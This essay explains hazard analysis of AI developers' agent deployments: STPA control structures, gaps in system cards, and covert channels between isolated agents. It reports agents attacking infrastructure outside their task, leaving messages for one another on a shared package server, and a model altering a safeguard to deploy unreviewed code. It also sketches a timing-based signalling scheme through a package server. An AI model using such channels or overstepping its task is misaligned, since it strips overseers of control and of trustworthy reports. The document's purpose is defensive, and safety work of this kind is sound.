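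## STPA control structures applied to AI developers

The control structures used in STPA show who can give orders to whom, unlike data flow diagrams, which show where data goes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed STPA because analysts using older methods looked for broken parts, and some accidents happen when nothing has broken.

### Accidents with no broken part

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that slowed its descent with engines and had to shut them off on landing. Sensors in the legs signalled to the software when the craft had landed, but also produced false signals as the legs unfolded. The software's requirements didn't cover these false signals, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. Its engineers had started it early to spread out the processor's work.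 The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut the engines off 40 metres above the ground, even though the sensors had behaved as expected and the software had met its requirements.

Rental cars once brought a ferry service in Washington state to a standstill. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as every parked car does on a ferry. The device worked as designed, and a diagram of the car would not have helped anyone foresee the problem unless it included the ferry.

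Traditional hazard analysis splits a system into parts, estimates how often each will fail and combines the results. Leveson argues that this works only if the parts act independently and behave the same way together as they do alone, with no feedback loops or other indirect effects between them. Modern software often doesn't meet these conditions. An analyst using STPA therefore looks for ways control over the whole system could be inadequate.

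Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many more. They are judging their own method, though, and their handbook, a practical guide, doesn't present the data.

### The four steps, worked on a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to the case of an AI company that lets a coding agent write and run code on its internal systems. Most of the example below comes from their tables.

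The analyst first lists losses, which are outcomes the company can't accept, and hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses, including theft or leakage of the company's intellectual property and loss of human control over its code or infrastructure. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. Reversing this hazard gives a constraint, that the safeguards must always match what the model can do.

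The second step is to draw the control structure. Higher boxes have authority over lower ones, so commands run down the page and feedback runs up. Carlucci and colleagues drew boxes for a safety and security team, a software engineer, the agent and the company's codebase. The engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The safety team can also stop it, or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The agent is itself a controller, because it writes code and runs commands that change the codebase. Each controller has what STPA calls a process model, its belief about the state of what it controls. Feedback is supposed to keep that belief accurate.

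In the third step, the analyst takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The safety team doesn't stop the agent when it is producing harmful output. |
| Giving the command | The safety team stops an agent that is working normally, perhaps halfway through a change to the code. |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The safety team stops the agent only after it has produced the harmful output. |
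| Ending it too soon or continuing it too long | The safety team suspends the agent's network access but restores it before finding out what went wrong. |

The last example is an addition. The fourth kind applies only to commands that last for some time, and Carlucci and colleagues left it blank for all seven commands they examined. They obtained 22 unsafe control actions from the other three kinds. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds "provably complete", but this claim covers only the ways a command on the diagram can be unsafe. An analyst won't consider a command they have left off the diagram.

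The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a correct command could fail to work. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, gives this step a more formal structure, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. Carlucci and colleagues used it to sort their explanations into four groups. For the command to stop the agent, they include these:

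- The safety team has the right information but needs approvals that take too long.
- An alert about the agent sits in a queue, so the team doesn't know that anything is wrong.
- The team sends the command, but it goes to the wrong instance.
- The command reaches the right instance, but programs that the agent started earlier keep running.

None of these explanations requires the model to malfunction, so testing the model alone would probably miss them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) also applied the method to an AI company's internal agent and found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

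### Controls with nobody in charge

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. The first, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is for systems that exist only as a written concept. They compiled a concept document for their imaginary AI company and turned it into a 21-row table. Each row names a controller, what it does, what it acts on and how it learns the result. If the sources didn't say who was in charge of a safeguard, the researchers wrote "absent" rather than guessing, except for practices so common that a failure to mention them wouldn't suggest a company lacked them.

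The table has 15 controllers, and the researchers found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in it. Four actions have no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model can access
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
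- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Several of the technical safeguards had a similar gap. The sources describe the software that enforces access rules, lists of permitted commands, automated security tests and sandboxes, but don't identify who writes the underlying policies. Code reviewers check one change at a time, so nobody is clearly responsible for noticing when many small exceptions have made a policy much weaker. The sources also name an executive who can allow a model into internal use before its audit is complete, but they name nobody with the corresponding power to cut back a model's use.

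These gaps are in public documents and may not exist in the companies themselves. In a second pass, the researchers checked each requirement against other evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked it met, violated or unknown. Each "unknown" became something for the company to disclose.

Writing "absent" in a table deals well with the problem seen in the fault-tree experiments, where people largely overlooked causes that had no label. But the table includes a row only if some source mentions at least part of it. STECA can therefore reveal that nobody is in charge of pausing a model, because the sources mention that someone can pause it. It is much less likely to reveal an influence that no source mentions.

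### Delay and gradual erosion

The STPA results emphasize delay. Carlucci and colleagues drew on OpenAI's public account, which gave a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an agent's interaction and human review. Anthropic reported that its staff reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week. An agent may do a great deal in half an hour, and some agents work on one task for a day, so the safety team could make the right decision too late. A control structure doesn't make this obvious, because the feedback arrow looks the same whether the information takes a second or a week to arrive.

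For problems that develop slowly, the researchers used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Its diagrams show activities, such as writing code or reviewing it, and how the output of each one affects the others. The analyst then asks what would happen if several activities were at the poor end of their normal range at once. Carlucci and colleagues described four patterns that could weaken a company's safeguards without anything breaking:

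| Pattern | How it weakens the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Correlated drift | Permission exceptions pile up, staff delete alerts that never catch anything, and review rules stay the same while the amount of code grows. |
| A new model | The company upgrades the agent overnight, but has adjusted its monitoring to the old one. |
| Saturation of the codebase | The agent writes more and more of the tests and documentation against which reviewers judge its later work. |
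| Anchored review | Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, and end up checking whether the code matches the explanation. |

Correlated drift matters most for anyone relying on several layers of protection. The pressure to work faster can weaken permissions, monitoring and code review in the same period, even though a diagram shows them as separate barriers. Timing also makes this worse, since the monitor may deliver its risk score after a reviewer has accepted the code.

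All four patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that any of them is happening. FRAM is a method for studying how people actually work, but they had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. FRAM also assumes that everyone is trying to do the job properly, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to avoid monitoring. The researchers discarded two other patterns, one because the safeguards they had assumed made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

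### Was there a second agent in the diagram?

Carlucci and colleagues published their paper in June 2026, about a month before the OpenAI incident became public, so it is a natural test of what careful analysts would draw without hindsight. The incident involved many agents and a package server they shared. Would an analyst working from the paper's diagrams have thought to ask about either?

The STPA control structure has no second agent and no shared service other than the codebase. Yet the analysis includes the possibility of stopping the wrong instance, which makes sense only if several are running. Because a single box stands for any of these instances, the diagram can't show an arrow from one to another.

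Their concept document also describes at least one setting in which agents run in parallel, each in its own sandbox, and share findings and code by design. It adds that developers recognize the risk of models finding unmonitored channels, or using communication between instances to get around restrictions on a single instance. The STECA table includes the parallel agents but treats them as one process for the company to control. None of its 21 rows is specifically about what the agents pass to one another.

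The FRAM diagram includes a shared service, the activity of providing infrastructure. It gives the agent computing power and access to files and the network, and gives the monitoring team its logging tools. But the researchers treated this activity as a stable background condition with outputs and no inputs, so the diagram has no arrow through which the agent could change the infrastructure. In the example of agents A and B, the missing arrow is the one that carries requests to the package server, which is the first half of the route from A to B.

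So the relevant facts were in the written sources, and they dropped out as the analysis moved from text to diagrams. The paper's scenario was a coding agent doing everyday work at a generic company, while the incident arose in a security evaluation, so the omission doesn't count as a failure to predict the incident. The researchers also kept their models simple on purpose, because a full model would have been too dense for an exploratory study. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a simple model and adding detail later, and a second round might well have split the agent's box in two.

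Competent analysts can follow the method, know that agents communicate, and still produce a control structure that gives a reader no reason to ask about that communication. We can't tell from the paper whether the main cause was the hierarchical layout or the level of detail, since the STPA diagram combined a strict hierarchy with very few boxes.

Other analysts might have drawn the control structure differently, because choosing the losses, deciding where the system ends and deciding what counts as a controller all require judgement. Carlucci and colleagues call their findings "one defensible application of each method". They regard this variation as normal for qualitative safety work, where the aim is to let others inspect the judgements. That is fair for research, but a company that uses a single analysis to argue that its system is safe can't tell which hazards are missing only because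 of how one team drew the boxes. An easy check would be to have two teams draw the structure separately and compare the results.

### Influence that runs sideways

A more general criticism of control structures is that they have no natural place to show one controlled process influencing another beside it, because commands go down and feedback goes up. STPA's third step makes this worse, since analysts look for unsafe control actions by going through the commands. If agent A affects agent B without giving it a command, the table of unsafe control actions has no row for that influence.

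Some of the handbook's advice adds to the difficulty. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to label arrows with the information they carry and to ignore the physical medium at first. For example, they advise against the label "Shared bus", which refers to a connection that several parts use to exchange signals. They also say that control structures don't usually show purely physical relationships, such as two components being close enough for fire to spread between them. Leaving out these details keeps the diagram readable and lets engineers begin before they have chosen their hardware. But the diagram could then show two agents that get their packages from the same server as two separate loops.

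The notation is more flexible than this criticism suggests. Leveson and Thomas allow horizontal arrows between controllers at the same level, for information that is neither a command nor feedback. A coding agent counts as a controller because it controls the codebase, so an analyst could draw an arrow from A to B, but would first have to suspect the connection. The handbook also notes that confusing a command with feedback usually does little harm because the fourth step will pick up the same problem, but this doesn't help when the arrow is missing altogether.

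A stronger defence is that the fourth step directs attention beyond the diagram. The handbook has analysts consider feedback that doesn't exist, conflicting commands from other controllers, and outside disturbances. Thomas has them ask why a process might not respond as expected to the right command. Suppose B's engineer gives B a proper instruction and B does something else. One explanation is that B downloaded something A had changed on the package server. An analyst could reach that explanation even if the diagram had no arrow between A and B.

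The question is open-ended, though, so the analyst has to think of the answer. It resembles the branch for "all other problems" in the car fault tree, which even experienced mechanics underestimated. Step four probably catches some sideways influences, but relying on it to catch all of them would be unwise.

Johnson's 2017 MIT thesis, *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, supervised by Leveson, extends STPA to deal with the problem more directly. Johnson acknowledges that existing methods gave analysts little guidance on coordination between decision makers who depend on one another. The extension, STPA-Coordination, adds steps based on four ways coordination can go wrong and nine elements of coordination. A case study on integrating drones into military and civil flight operations identified hazardous situations that the official analysis had not. Johnson also adapted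 a related accident investigation method and applied it to a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile.

In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), Kopeikin, another of Leveson's students, extends the analysis to combinations of commands that are unsafe together. For instance, two controllers might each leave a task to the other, both try to do it, or lose track of it during a handover. The number of combinations grows quickly, so Kopeikin uses an algorithm that keeps it manageable by working at a more abstract level. Applied to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the method found causes of accidents that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed.

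These results are encouraging, although the person who designed each extension also carried out the comparison. Both theses also concern aircraft and weapons, where the analyst generally knows which controllers need to work together. OpenAI gave its agents separate containers and didn't intend them to be a team. An analyst who assumed the agents worked separately would have had little reason to choose a method for studying teamwork. Carlucci and colleagues used neither extension.

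### Using language models to run STPA

STPA is slow, and few software developers are trained in it. Language models can fill in tables quickly, so researchers have tried using them for parts of the analysis.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The process produced 145 possible losses for 20 groups of people and organizations, and then 1,159 hazards. Going through the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The researchers say they wouldn't have anticipated some of the hazards otherwise, such as the app sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. With human supervision, they merged the hazards into 50. Leveson and Thomas recommend only seven to ten, because a long list makes it harder to notice what is missing. Hong and colleagues found that developers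 still had to judge which suggestions mattered.

Carlucci and colleagues used language models in all three of their analyses. For STPA, a model generated about 250 explanations for the unsafe control actions, and a separate instance of the model grouped them into 35 types. The researchers checked the results but warn that this kind of help can skew which scenarios people consider. They present their findings as candidates for further investigation.

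The choice of model can greatly change how many unsafe control actions an analysis produces. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs the whole STPA method, tested with five models on an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. When the researchers repeated the analysis with four of the models and different random seeds, each model's totals usually changed little, so chance doesn't explain the gap. A longer list isn't necessarily better, but a company that used only one of these models wouldn't know how much another would have added.

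Stronger models may miss less. Tetteh and colleagues also had their tool analyse its own design, and checked whether the results covered eight safety rules they had worked out for such tools. Two older models covered three between them, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered all eight.

The tool has a sensible protection against careless omissions. For every command in the control structure, ordinary software creates a blank for each of the four kinds of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill in the blank or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model also drafts the control structure. If it leaves out a second agent, the software creates no blanks for that agent, and the completeness check misses the omission. The tool can compare the structures that different models draft, which would help unless they all leave out the same thing. Because the models had given the same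 controllers different names, an early version of that comparison reported total disagreement.

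## System cards and the system they describe

Carlucci and colleagues drew their control structure partly from system cards. Despite the name, most of a typical system card is about a model.

### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, researchers led by Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, proposed the model card, a short document giving a machine-learning model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. Meta published a system card in 2022 for the software that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. The card covered a chain of steps, because several models and some ordinary software together decide what a person sees. OpenAI also called the documents for its releases system cards, including the one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic called its documents model cards until 2025.

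The newer cards are much longer, but their main subject is again a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 introduces the model as "the latest large language model from Anthropic" and describes the tests the company ran before release.

Few agents have their own system card. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gathered public information about 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, although a case study in the same paper gives the number as two. Developers documented a sandbox or similar isolation for nine of the 30 agents and published no internal safety results for 25. Of the index's 240 entries on safety, 135 are blank.

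A blank entry doesn't mean a safeguard is missing, because Staufer and colleagues recorded what was public and didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. They are concerned about the lack of agent-specific testing because dangerous behaviour can come from an agent's planning, tools and memory as well as from its model.

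### What one card covers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 90 figures. OpenAI published it on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face incident, when it had every reason to be clear about isolation. The main part of the card, leaving aside the appendices on later products, covers the deployed system unevenly:

| Part of the system | What the card describes | What it leaves out |
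|---|---|---|
| Weights | General kinds of training, and encryption of saved copies | The model's size and structure |
| Harness | The effect of a policy on when an agent must ask the user's permission | The full instructions that the model receives in each product |
| Monitoring | What the monitors read, when they can pause a conversation, and which products they cover | Which model looks for misaligned behaviour in live use |
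| Sandboxes and networks | Stricter isolation for higher-risk research, with continuous automated tests | The services that sandboxes share, and the connections they allow |
| Other agents | Tests of whether agents look for one another or follow one another's messages | How often agents working for the same user in one Codex harness communicate |
| Use inside OpenAI | Monitoring, a restricted early period, and tests before internal use | What the internal agents can reach |

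In internal testing, OpenAI noticed that agents working for the same user communicated with each other. It points out that none of the card's measurements captures this.

The card's section on security controls has only a few sentences on isolation. They describe measures to stop a compromised "workload or supporting service" from reaching the internet or other internal networks, but don't name any supporting service. In the example of agents A and B, a reader wouldn't know from this description that there was a package server, and so would have no reason to ask whether A could use it to affect B.

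### The same weights in different harnesses

The card has far more detail about the model's behaviour, but that behaviour depends partly on the harness. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created a test based on ExploitGym, a set of challenges in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The test measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task. In its incident report, OpenAI states that this tendency can drop more than 100-fold with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). OpenAI also reports a drop to less than 1% of the baseline with the harness of Codex, its coding agent.

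OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary and doesn't give the number of runs or the rates behind the comparison. "Can drop" may describe the best result rather than a typical one. The baseline was the lighter, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The harness and the prompt changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Even so, the result makes it risky to describe a model with a single number. The Astra card includes a test of this kind, using the hardest ExploitGym problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on infrastructure outside its task 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. A 100-fold reduction would lower GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in this test to about one attempt in 180. The higher figure is more relevant to a laboratory running the model without safeguards, and the lower one to a customer using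 the finished product.

An analyst can't just apply the same correction to every model, as another result in the card shows. OpenAI tested four models on office tasks designed to tempt them into harmful mistakes, such as making unauthorized payments. It ran the tests with and without the policy on asking permission, and counted how often something went wrong:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
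|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for the three older models but made little difference to Astra, whose rate was already much lower. It also reversed the order of Luna and Sol, although the gaps between them are small.

Astra's behaviour still depends on its harness in other ways. In one test, an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board where other agents appeared to have left improper instructions. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs in the main test. It did so in none when OpenAI repeated the test in the harness for "dots", a product made up of always-on agents. The dots harness includes a rule against dealing with outside agents unless the user asks. Astra didn't follow the instructions in either version of the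 test.

The wording of a task can matter as much as the software around the model. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems. They are still useful outside evidence that a small change in context can greatly alter what the same weights do.

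### One name, several systems

A product name can also cover several different technical setups. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September and marked the incident resolved on 17 September. There were three separate faults:

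- Anthropic's software sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*.
- A misconfiguration put odd characters or broken code into some answers.
- A compiler, which translates software into instructions for a particular chip, introduced an error on Google's chips. It affected the step that picks the most likely next words, so Claude chose poorer ones too often.

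None of these faults was in the weights. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, snowan's summary of the company's account, Anthropic ran Claude on three families of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sold access through its own service and two cloud platforms. It required the setups to be strictly equivalent. A diagram showing Claude Sonnet 4 as one box would therefore have matched the intended design, but the running system differed from that design for several weeks.

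Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix wasn't complete on Google's cloud until 16 September or on Amazon's until 18 September, according to the timeline in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues*. In the meantime, the same model could behave differently depending on which supplier a customer bought it from.

The published accounts describe worse answers, not failed safeguards. But the model also generates refusals word by word, on the same servers and chips as any other answer. A safety test on one platform is therefore only indirect evidence about another, unless somebody has checked that the two are equivalent. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Outsiders would have had even less chance of finding the causes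 because, according to a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company doesn't usually publish this much about its infrastructure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Readers therefore need the correct name on a chart to know which safeguards were in place. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had to change "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

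The name "GPT-6 Astra" covers even more variation. One outside group tested a near-final version, while another tested a pre-release copy and a version that OpenAI had prepared to help without refusing. Behaviour can also vary with a customer's access. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a trial attack that proves a software flaw is real, compared with 92% through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security defenders.

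Safeguards also vary with how a customer connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't apply its misalignment monitoring to Astra in one programming interface, because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. In another, some requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can check them one at a time but can't combine them into a full record of the agent's work or automatically pause the agent.

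Other companies' products can be even harder to identify precisely. Staufer and colleagues found that nine of the 30 agents in their index explicitly let users choose between models from different providers. A safety result for one of these agents means little unless we know which model it was using.

### Use before release

Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, but their staff use the model and run automated tests on it before then. The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would not have had a launch card. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was available to customers, but the instances in the incident ran in evaluations, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests and with other safeguards reduced.

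OpenAI had a good reason for this difference. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, and a refusal gives little information about a model's skill. But this meant that OpenAI ran highly capable agents with fewer safeguards than its customers' agents had. A reader who assumed the product's safeguards covered every use of the model would have badly underestimated the risk.

The Astra card partly deals with this problem. It has a section on internal deployment, and OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own coding agents to estimate how Astra would behave on similar work. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of the 34, Astra altered a safeguard to try to deploy unreviewed code. OpenAI considers these results more informative about its internal risks than about risks to customers. They help a reader judge how often an internal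 agent may overstep its instructions, but not which systems it could then damage.

### Why developers leave things out

Developers can fairly reply that they write system cards for disclosure, not as hazard analyses. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report that the company's safety advisers used before recommending the launch. That report contains details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, including some that could help attackers. A service missing from the card may well appear in the report, and someone inside the company may be responsible for the safeguards that Carlucci and colleagues found unassigned.

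The concern about attackers is also reasonable. OpenAI tested whether its models could break 22 pieces of software of the kinds it uses to contain or process their work. Astra broke ten of them. All but one of the flaws were unknown to the software's makers, so OpenAI withheld the names of the affected products while it worked on disclosing the flaws to them. Publishing a precise diagram with software versions and permitted connections could help an attacker in a similar way to publishing those names.

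This justifies withholding some details, but not everything about the structure. An attacker would gain much less from learning that agents in separate sandboxes share a package server than from learning the server's version and address. OpenAI could also give selected outside experts a full list of shared services, as it did with the detailed biological attack scenarios it left out of the card.

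Developers sometimes report that parts they meant to keep separate were connected. Anthropic has disclosed that private reasoning reached the code that scored a model during training. The Astra card describes a smaller example. A biology test gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know that exactly one was correct, but some intermediate versions worked it out from a variable name in the test environment that included the phrase "single_true". OpenAI retired the test, partly for this reason. Such reports are valuable, but they cover only the connections that developers have found and chosen to disclose.

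### Checking a claim of isolation

Suppose a system card states that every agent runs in an isolated sandbox. To check this, a reader would first need a list of the services the sandboxes share and what an agent can do through each one. For a package server, the reader needs to know whether an agent can only download packages or can also create files, change what other agents receive or make the server contact another machine. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for its package server, and they used it to leave messages for one another without exploiting any flaw. A security test that looked only for software flaws could have missed this.

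The card should also identify the versions tested, both of the model and of the software that contains it, because a sandbox that held against one model may not hold against its replacement, even if the sandbox is unchanged. In OpenAI's test of 22 pieces of software, GPT-5.6 Sol broke one and Astra broke ten.

The harness matters for the same reason. If the testers used the production harness, the model may have rarely attempted to escape mainly because the harness's instructions discouraged it. To test the sandbox itself, they need an agent that is trying to escape, preferably with the same safeguards turned off as in the riskiest internal use.

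An entry in such a card could be short. For example, a developer could write that all evaluation runs share a package server, that agents can read from it but not write to it, and that a named version of the model failed in all 500 attempts to pass a message through it. This wouldn't prove isolation, because even if the attempts were independent, 500 failures would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a developer that ran 1,000 agents could expect about six to succeed.

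## Channels that no arrow shows

Before developers can test whether messages pass through a package server, they have to notice that it might carry them. Security researchers have spent more than 50 years studying how to find such paths, starting with those between programs that shared one large computer.

### A program that must keep a secret

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to its owner. Blocking access to other files isn't enough, because the program has less obvious ways to leak:

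- The owner receives a copy of the bill, so the program can encode a few bits in the amount charged.
- Many systems stop one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The confined program can open a file or leave it alone, and the owner's program can find out which by trying to open it too.
- The program can switch between heavy and light use of the machine, and the owner's program can watch how fast its own work runs.

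Engineers on Multics, an early shared operating system, saw the third method demonstrated. According to a first-hand account on the Multicians website, someone typed "trojan horse" into one process, and another process printed it a little later with an occasional wrong letter. The writer concluded that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel."

Lampson used the term "covert channel" for paths that nobody designed to carry information, such as the load on the machine. Later researchers also apply it to tricks like the one with the locked file. A program that leaks information usually leaves its customer no evidence, unlike one that gives wrong answers. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

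### What a missing arrow means, exactly

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a precise meaning to the claim that one party can't affect another, which they called noninterference. Imagine recording every command that a system receives, deleting the commands from one group of users, and running the rest again from the start. If a second group sees the same thing both times, whatever the commands were, the first group doesn't interfere with it. In symbols:

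⟦w⟧ᵤ = ⟦p_G(w)⟧ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′

- G is the group whose actions shouldn't matter, such as agent A.
- G′ is the group that shouldn't notice them, such as agent B.
- w is a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it.
- p_G(w) is the same sequence with G's commands deleted.
- ⟦w⟧ᵤ is what user u sees after the system starts in its initial state and carries out w.

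Suppose the package server fetches a package from the internet the first time an agent asks for it, then keeps a copy. A requests an obscure package, and B requests the same one soon afterwards. B gets it immediately, but would have had to wait if A hadn't requested it first. If B can tell the difference, A interferes with B, even though B receives the same package either way.

The definition also suggests running the system with and without A's actions and comparing what B sees. One difference disproves noninterference, but proving it requires a mathematical argument about the whole system.

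Even a proof of noninterference depends on what the analyst counts as visible to B. Goguen and Meseguer use an output function to represent everything the system shows a user, and they set aside information that users get in other ways. If the function covers the packages B receives but not how long they take to arrive, an analyst could prove noninterference for the model of the server while the real server leaks information through timing.

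The formula also rules out indirect influence, which a single missing arrow does not. In the encryption device described in Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), the receiving side is meant to affect the sending side, but only through the encryption unit or the bypass. Rushby uses a definition from Haigh and Young that allows this effect only if one of those two parts acts in between. An analyst who applies this looser rule to the agents may conclude that the design permits A to influence B through the package server, so the stricter formula is needed if the agents' work must be independent.

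### Finding the path with a table

Noninterference defines exactly what a gap means but doesn't show the analyst where to look for exceptions. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) provides a procedure for finding them. The analyst makes a table with a column for each operation and a row for each property that processes might read or change, including incidental ones such as whether a file is locked. An R in a cell means the operation references the property, so the operation's result can depend on it. An M means the operation can modify the property.

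The drawing of A, B, the package server and the reviewer has no box for the machines that run the model. Suppose that A and B use the same model server. It keeps some of its work on earlier prompts in a cache to save time, and it processes several requests together in a batch. Kemmerer uses one column per operation, whoever performs it, but separate columns for A and B make the path between them easier to see:

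| Property | A requests a package | B requests a package | A prompts the model | B prompts the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's task | R | (R) | R | (R) |
| B's task | (R) | R | (R) | R |
| Packages stored on the package server | R, M | R, M | – | – |
| Prompts in the model server's cache | – | – | R, M | R, M |
| Size of the current batch | – | – | R, M | R, M |

The entries in brackets come from a second pass through the table. The result of B's package request depends on which packages the server has stored. A's requests can change which packages are stored, and A's choice of packages depends on A's task. The result of B's request therefore depends indirectly on A's task, so the analyst adds an R. Kemmerer repeats this step until there is nothing more to add.

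The row for A's task now has an R in both of B's columns, which means B might learn about A's task through either server. A careful reader could have found the path through the package server, because the drawing shows that server and its arrows. The drawing doesn't show the path through the model server.

These entries only make a channel possible. The analyst still has to check that the sender can force the change, that the receiver can detect it, and that the two can coordinate. If the signal is a delay, the receiver also needs a clock. A and B could meet these conditions with an agreed list of 100 obscure packages. A would request some of them, and B would then request all 100 and time each download, receiving up to 100 bits. B could read the message only once, because its own requests would make the server store the rest of the packages. A could also affect B's work by accident, without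 an agreed code.

Kemmerer reports that the method revealed several channels in the design of a secure network device. The fastest could carry 5,000 bits per second, though 20 was typical. The designers changed the device to block or slow the channels. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the matrix to the design of a secure Honeywell computer and again found covert channels.

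The matrix makes an analyst consider every combination of the listed properties and operations, but it leaves out any resource that nobody lists. Kemmerer doesn't claim that the method finds every channel. A matrix based on a written description can't reveal them all, so the analyst should make another from the program's code, which an outsider with only a system card can't do.

### Response times that reveal other people's prompts

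Researchers can test these ideas on commercial AI services that use prompt caches. If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can reuse its work on that text and reply sooner. A diagram of the service would show each customer sending prompts and receiving answers, with no arrow between customers. But if customers share a cache, one of them can infer from a quick reply that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

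Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. From one account, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. From another account, they then sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. They measured 250 response times for these matching prompts and 250 for new random prompts. Random prompts had practically no chance of matching by accident, so a consistent difference meant that one account's activity was affecting the other's response times.

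Tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, unrelated customers shared a cache for at least one model. At OpenAI and Azure, that model turns text into numbers for uses such as search. The tests found no such sharing in the chat models they covered there.

Each measurement gave the attacker only an uncertain answer about whether someone had recently sent a particular prompt, which the attacker had to guess beforehand. The average precision, which summarizes how well an attacker can pick out prompts in the cache, was mostly around 0.8, where 1 is perfect. It fell to chance for very short prompts. Gu and colleagues couldn't find a practical way to reconstruct an unknown prompt, partly because testing a guess puts that guess in the cache. They note that the attack may be easier when the prompt is a standard form with a few private details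 filled in.

After the problem was reported, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations. Giving each user a separate cache closes the path between users entirely. A provider could also keep a shared cache but delay quick replies so they look like slow ones. Lampson proposed a similar remedy he called masking, in which the system makes a program's visible use of the machine match what the customer specified, slowing the program if necessary.

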